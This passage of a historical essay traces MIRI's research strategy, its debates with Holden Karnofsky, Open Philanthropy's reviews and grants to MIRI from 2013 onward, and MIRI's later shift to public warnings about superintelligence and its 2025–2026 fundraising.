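In a related theorem, Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could write a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not. Participants in the workshop found a way around this by replacing truth with probability. Christiano and colleagues published the result in 2013 as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

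Their system assigns a probability P to every sentence, and its language includes a symbol for P, so that sentences can be about the system's own probabilities. The probabilities must obey a reflection principle. For any sentence φ and any rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In other words, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does.

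Now take a sentence G that says "the probability of G is below p", where p is some number between 0 and 1.

- Suppose that P(G) is below p. The system is then certain that it is below p, which is what G says, so it must give G a probability of 1. But 1 is not below p.
- Suppose that P(G) is above p. The system is then certain that G is false and must give it a probability of 0. But 0 is not above p.

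P(G) must therefore equal p exactly. This causes no contradiction, because the principle applies only to ranges that extend both above and below the true value. The system assigns probability 1 to P(G) being within any margin of p, however small, but only probability p to P(G) being below p, the same probability it assigns to G. It avoids the paradox because its information about its own probabilities can be arbitrarily precise without being exact.

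Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities obeying this principle exist, but their proof gives no way to compute them. The result also did not remove the Löbian obstacle, although MIRI considered it one possible route to a solution.

### Mathematics first

The institute had announced in December 2012 that it would shift its focus from movement-building to research. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) published the details in April. It planned to put much less effort into public outreach and to prioritize the mathematics of Friendly AI in its research.

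Muehlhauser gave two reasons for reducing outreach. He was not sure that more of it would achieve much, and centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

The choice of mathematics depended more on what research MIRI could get for its money. Its expository papers had been useful, but it now had enough of them, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing a book on superintelligence. Strategic research, which asks how AI will develop and what would help, was valuable, but very few people could do it well. Academics also tended to ignore it because it crosses disciplines and depends on assumptions that many of them reject. The philosophical problems of Friendly AI, such as working out what humans would want if they knew more, were still too poorly understood for anyone to state precisely.

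A mathematician can understand a precisely stated problem quickly, and may enjoy it without caring about AI. As evidence, Muehlhauser noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of the workshop's result within hours of its posting. This shows MIRI could get a leading mathematician's attention, but it isn't evidence that the result would make AI safer. Similarly, most of the reasons for the new strategy explain why mathematics was easier to commission and publish than the alternatives, but not why it was the most important part of the problem. Muehlhauser hoped the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones, as had happened with probability and information.

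Muehlhauser did not name Karnofsky's critique among his reasons for the new strategy, and the August 2011 plan, written before the critique, had already included solving open problems in Friendly AI theory. But the new strategy did answer two of Karnofsky's complaints. The staff would now spend more of their time on the theory they said was essential, and outsiders could check a proof far more easily than they could judge a million words of essays.

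Muehlhauser had spoken of millions of dollars a year in his reply to Karnofsky, but he now expected a workshop to cost about $5,000. He preferred to run several before hiring anyone, so that MIRI could learn how to produce this kind of research.

### What MIRI produced in 2013

MIRI held five workshops in 2013, and 35 different researchers took part. The first lasted three weeks in April. Its 12 participants tried as many problems as possible, though only five stayed throughout. The other four workshops lasted a week each. Participants made less progress per day in July than in April, but a November meeting in Oxford and a December one on the same topics led to seven technical reports.

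Patrick LaVictoire's work on the prisoner's dilemma produced one of the clearest results of the April workshop. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. LaVictoire and colleagues studied computer programs that play the game and can read each other's code. One of their programs cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

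This program cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each might seem to be waiting for the other. Both programs can prove that they will cooperate if there is a proof that they cooperate. By Löb's theorem, which also prevents an AI from trusting its successor, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So a proof that the programs cooperate exists, and given enough time to search, both find it and cooperate.

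In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous 12 years combined. He admitted that this was not surprising, since MIRI had never before concentrated on publishing such work. The earlier publications were a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He thought that if unpublished work was included, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops made that year.

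The workshops attracted able people, but few established researchers. Fifteen of the 35 participants had a PhD, and three were assistant professors or more senior. Nearly all were under 30. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know the related literature and how to get a paper through peer review. The workshops had also led to less independent research than he had hoped. The leading researchers he wanted as collaborators most often complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that understanding it took more effort than they were willing to make. Karnofsky had called the institute's arguments vague in 2012, and the move to mathematics had evidently not fixed the problem.

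Outreach had surprising results. Muehlhauser found little sign that talks about the dangers of AI had helped, except at a conference for people already interested in doing good effectively. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story had done better. Muehlhauser usually asked new donors and people newly doing useful research how they had first come across MIRI or its friends, and the story was now the most common answer, followed by the Sequences. His informal survey covered only people who stayed, but it is some evidence against Karnofsky's view that popular writing was a distraction. MIRI had given away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the story's opening chapters and planned to give Yudkowsky more time to write the rest in 2014.

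MIRI still had no good measure of its success. For strategic and expository research, it could list 16 interviews with experts and a dozen papers and book chapters, but Muehlhauser had only his impressions of what they had achieved. He suggested surveying the people MIRI hoped to influence. Karnofsky had asked in 2012 for goals by which outsiders could judge the institute, and the review contained counts of its output and frank opinions about its worth.

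At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser expected to hire two of the year's workshop participants. One recruit was Nate Soares, who taught himself the necessary mathematics while working at Google, with the help of a reading list on MIRI's website. He attended his first workshop in December 2013, and MIRI announced his hiring in March 2014. According to Timelines, he became executive director the following year.

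## MIRI and GiveWell's successors, 2013 to 2026

Karnofsky and MIRI's leaders kept arguing after 2012, and transcripts of two of their conversations are public. To the first, on 27 October 2013, Karnofsky brought Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who had been on his 2011 call with Tallinn. He told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy, though he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

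### Two conversations about strategy

In the first transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky described a simple plan to gather people who could solve the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and to find the money to pay them. He had little hope of handing MIRI's results to a careless AGI project thirty years later. He thought the builders would have to be far more worried than anyone working on AI in 2013 and design for safety from the start.

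Steinhardt doubted this. He thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in a project the builders can add it. Designing for safety from the ground up needs the least technical work, but somebody has to persuade the builders to do it. This was awkward for MIRI, which was cutting back its outreach at the time.

Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build within 10 or 20 years. It would see about as well as a person, but nobody would understand in detail how it classified things. Yudkowsky said he would be happy to put one inside a Friendly AI, as long as it only formed beliefs about the world and its designers understood the learning method. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about any part that rewrites the AI's own code, where one mistake could permanently change its goals.

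He did not think testing would catch such mistakes. A policy may work 10,000 times in simulation and then fail in the real world, where the cases differ from the simulated ones. A superintelligent AI would also face conditions that no earlier version had met. Steinhardt answered that a system so fragile would not work well in the first place. The brain has no single core that makes its decisions, he said, and it keeps working if it loses a part. Yudkowsky replied that people do break down outside the conditions they evolved in, and that they cannot edit their own code.

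The second conversation, on 16 January 2014, was about which disasters a philanthropist should try to prevent. Karnofsky preferred the term "global catastrophic risks", which covers existential risks and also disasters that humanity could recover from. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he accepted for the sake of argument that a future among the stars would be worth an enormous number of lives. He argued that humanity can get there only if the growth that began with the Industrial Revolution continues. Because that growth has lasted a very short time and nobody fully understands its causes, any unprecedented disaster might end it for good. He therefore saw little use in distinguishing disasters that could kill everyone from those that could not.

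Yudkowsky objected that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects is 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the dangers MIRI called existential, such as bioterrorism, were far more likely to cause a terrible setback than extinction. Yudkowsky agreed about bioterrorism and climate change. They differed over whether the long-term future depends mainly on present trends continuing or on something new, such as an AI that improves itself. If it depends mainly on something new, a funder who concentrates on familiar dangers will miss the most important one.

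### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

By then GiveWell Labs was working with Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, started in 2011. The couple have given away more than $4 billion, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they chose to build a separate project with GiveWell rather than hire their own foundation staff. GiveWell renamed the project Open Philanthropy in 2014, and it became an independent organisation in 2017. It researched causes and recommended grants, and Good Ventures supplied most of the money.

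Muehlhauser, who had written the institute's main reply to Karnofsky, left MIRI in 2015 to work for Karnofsky's organisation, GiveWell, where he joined this project. When Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI the next year, it named three other people as mainly responsible for the evaluation: Karnofsky, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had debated tiny probabilities with Karnofsky in 2010.

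### Karnofsky changes his mind

On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from being sceptical of work on AI risk to advocating it. He explained his reasons at length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

He explained that in 2012 he had relied heavily on the lack of expert support for the institute's arguments. If the danger was as important as the institute believed, he had reasoned, there should be a community of specialists who knew about it, and since they did not endorse the arguments, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to publish. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at those objections. He found that none of the institute's supporters could answer it well, while friends in technical fields often thought it obvious.

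Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues had no counterargument. They had never thought about the subject, or feared looking foolish if they discussed it. Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He thought it repeated MIRI's message more clearly and carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", another name for the difficulty of making an AI Friendly. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist.

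He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the dangers than Bostrom or some of MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky had also learned more about machine learning. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, produced the opaque programs that Yudkowsky had warned him about in 2012, but Karnofsky credited the field's progress for changing his mind. He still thought the tool approach might work, though he saw a greater risk that it would prove impractical.

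He also thought better of MIRI, writing that it had improved its operations and answered some of his criticisms, especially about its lack of focus. He no longer thought its staff relied on tiny chances of enormous benefits, and cited the January 2014 conversation as one reason. The staff generally argued that the key events had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

Karnofsky kept several of his old opinions. He still thought it unwise to back an idea without thorough investigation just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He thought many people in effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career, still undervalued feedback from trial and error. He also rejected the claim that nobody who cares about future generations can rationally give to GiveWell's recommended charities.

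He considered whether his social circle, which included his housemate Beckstead, had influenced him, and concluded that it had played a minor part. A reader may give that influence more weight, because Beckstead also led the investigation of MIRI that finished around the same time.

### The review of MIRI's research

Karnofsky accepted the danger, but that did not commit him to MIRI's way of addressing it. Open Philanthropy put far more effort into evaluating MIRI's approach than funders usually put into evaluating a charity. It asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. MIRI sent four results about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to prove, and one about how a formal system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

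The four technical advisers were Christopher Olah; Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's first result; and Amodei and Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI in 2013. Two of them read each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

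They thought MIRI had made limited progress. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive, although one praised the paper on self-reasoning as something few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the papers as a whole to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the solutions were especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less sure about the research's relevance than about MIRI's progress, partly because Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

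Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 anyway, about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its reasons for the smaller grant were that the reviewers might be wrong, that it was useful to have researchers looking for ways standard methods could fail, and that MIRI deserved credit for its past work. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, as early as 2001. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. But it complained that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, which had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on the day Karnofsky published his essay and called it its largest so far.

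MIRI responded in its fundraising appeal that autumn, tracing part of the disagreement to its pessimism about machine learning. It expected that only a few of the ways to build an AI smarter than people would let anyone align the result with human aims, and it doubted that methods like those of 2016 were among them. MIRI meant its theoretical work to steer the field towards designs that people could understand.

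In the discussion below the appeal, a MIRI staff member conceded that two of the papers were technically unimpressive. One of the proofs had taken less than a week. The staff member argued that the achievement was seeing what was wrong with existing theory and finding the right question, and that the reviewers had mostly judged something else. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that is right, the verdict is weak evidence against the research, but a funder also has almost no way to check the work from outside, which had been Karnofsky's complaint since 2011.

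One commenter doubted that even experts needed so much help from MIRI to appreciate its work. He bet Carl Shulman, a researcher whose reasoning Karnofsky had praised in his essay, $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable to MIRI's research. He lost, and Shulman sent the money to MIRI.

### Larger grants, 2017 to 2020

The fifth result in the review, logical induction, had not yet been written up, so no outside expert had judged it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed this method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on which statements will turn out true, and keeps adjusting the prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such a trader could exploit any pattern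 it found that the prices ignored, so over time the probabilities come to reflect every such pattern.

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, enough for about half of MIRI's budget. Its main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. It had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's work, so the larger grant depended heavily on one person's opinion. It had also made more grants in the field since 2016, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, and it claimed only that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

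Open Philanthropy set the amounts of the next two grants by combining the judgments of a committee of staff and outside advisers. MIRI (2019) first announced $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy added money that November, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives the final figure as $2,652,500. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750. Both times it said that its view of the pros and cons had not changed much, so the growth in the grants is poor evidence that MIRI's research had won it over.

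The 2020 grant was for two years. Together with the remainder of the previous grant, it covered about 60% of the spending MIRI (2020) expected. About $1.46 million of it was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and other funders paid his share. Including an earlier $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety, Open Philanthropy's support totaled $14,756,250, which matches the EA Forum's figure of over $14.7 million by July 2022.

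Open Philanthropy did not explain on its grant pages why it recommended no more grants after that. MIRI needed less help by then. MIRI (2025) wrote that support from 2020 and 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser, and its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It was also giving up most of the research that the grants had paid for. Either change could explain why the grants ended, but neither shows whether Open Philanthropy would have agreed to another.

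Good Ventures later became more selective about which recommendations it accepted. Muehlhauser, who posts on the forum as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. A critic who replied to him dated the wider change to after 2023, which is too late to explain the lack of a renewal in 2022.

### From research to public warning

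MIRI made its last large attempt at technical research in 2020 and 2021. In a discussion of MIRI (2025), an employee called the attempt the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing. Speaking personally, the employee defended the earlier mathematical work, many of whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. After about 2022, MIRI kept a small amount of technical research but mainly warned the public and policymakers that the race to build superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

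Its best-known warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments must agree to stop the race to build one. MIRI formed a team to study how such an agreement could work, including how to monitor the computers used for advanced AI. The team published a draft treaty. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect.

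The strategy was almost the reverse of the one Muehlhauser had announced in 2013. MIRI planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, more than on research or operations, and most of its research was now about policy. The new strategy also addressed the problem Steinhardt had raised, since a group that thinks AI developers must be careful from the start has to persuade them or get governments to restrain them.

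Muehlhauser agreed with part of the message. He wrote that since 2010 he had read the arguments as showing that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He was less certain when he gave weight to other people's views, and he thought Yudkowsky was too confident about a poorly understood technology. He wanted people who shared Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle. But he credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked quietly for years on things like export controls and company safety policies.

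Karnofsky had moved further from MIRI's position. He left Open Philanthropy and joined Amodei's company, Anthropic, which he believed could compete to build the most advanced systems while prioritizing safety. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but put the chance of a good outcome at roughly even. By contrast, Soares, now MIRI's president, was still calling for limits on advanced AI in October 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026), he thought AI could cause human extinction within a decade and had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years.

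### The 2025 fundraiser and the Moskovitz gift

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserve and wanted $16 million, enough for two years of expenses, so it set a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, promised to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI did not know how many of its old supporters would pay for public warnings and policy work.

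MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that about 350 donors had given $1.8 million, which the matching grant raised to $3.4 million. Returning donors supplied 62% of the direct gifts, so many people who had funded MIRI's mathematical research were also willing to fund its advocacy. The fundraiser was MIRI's most successful but fell short of its target, and in January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the difference.

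Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards, and MIRI announced the gift in June. It was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI and, with the other donations, roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI thanked Moskovitz alone and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025. In earlier announcements, MIRI had credited Open Philanthropy even when most of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The change suggests a personal gift, though MIRI did not say how it received the money or whether Coefficient Giving's staff had advised him.
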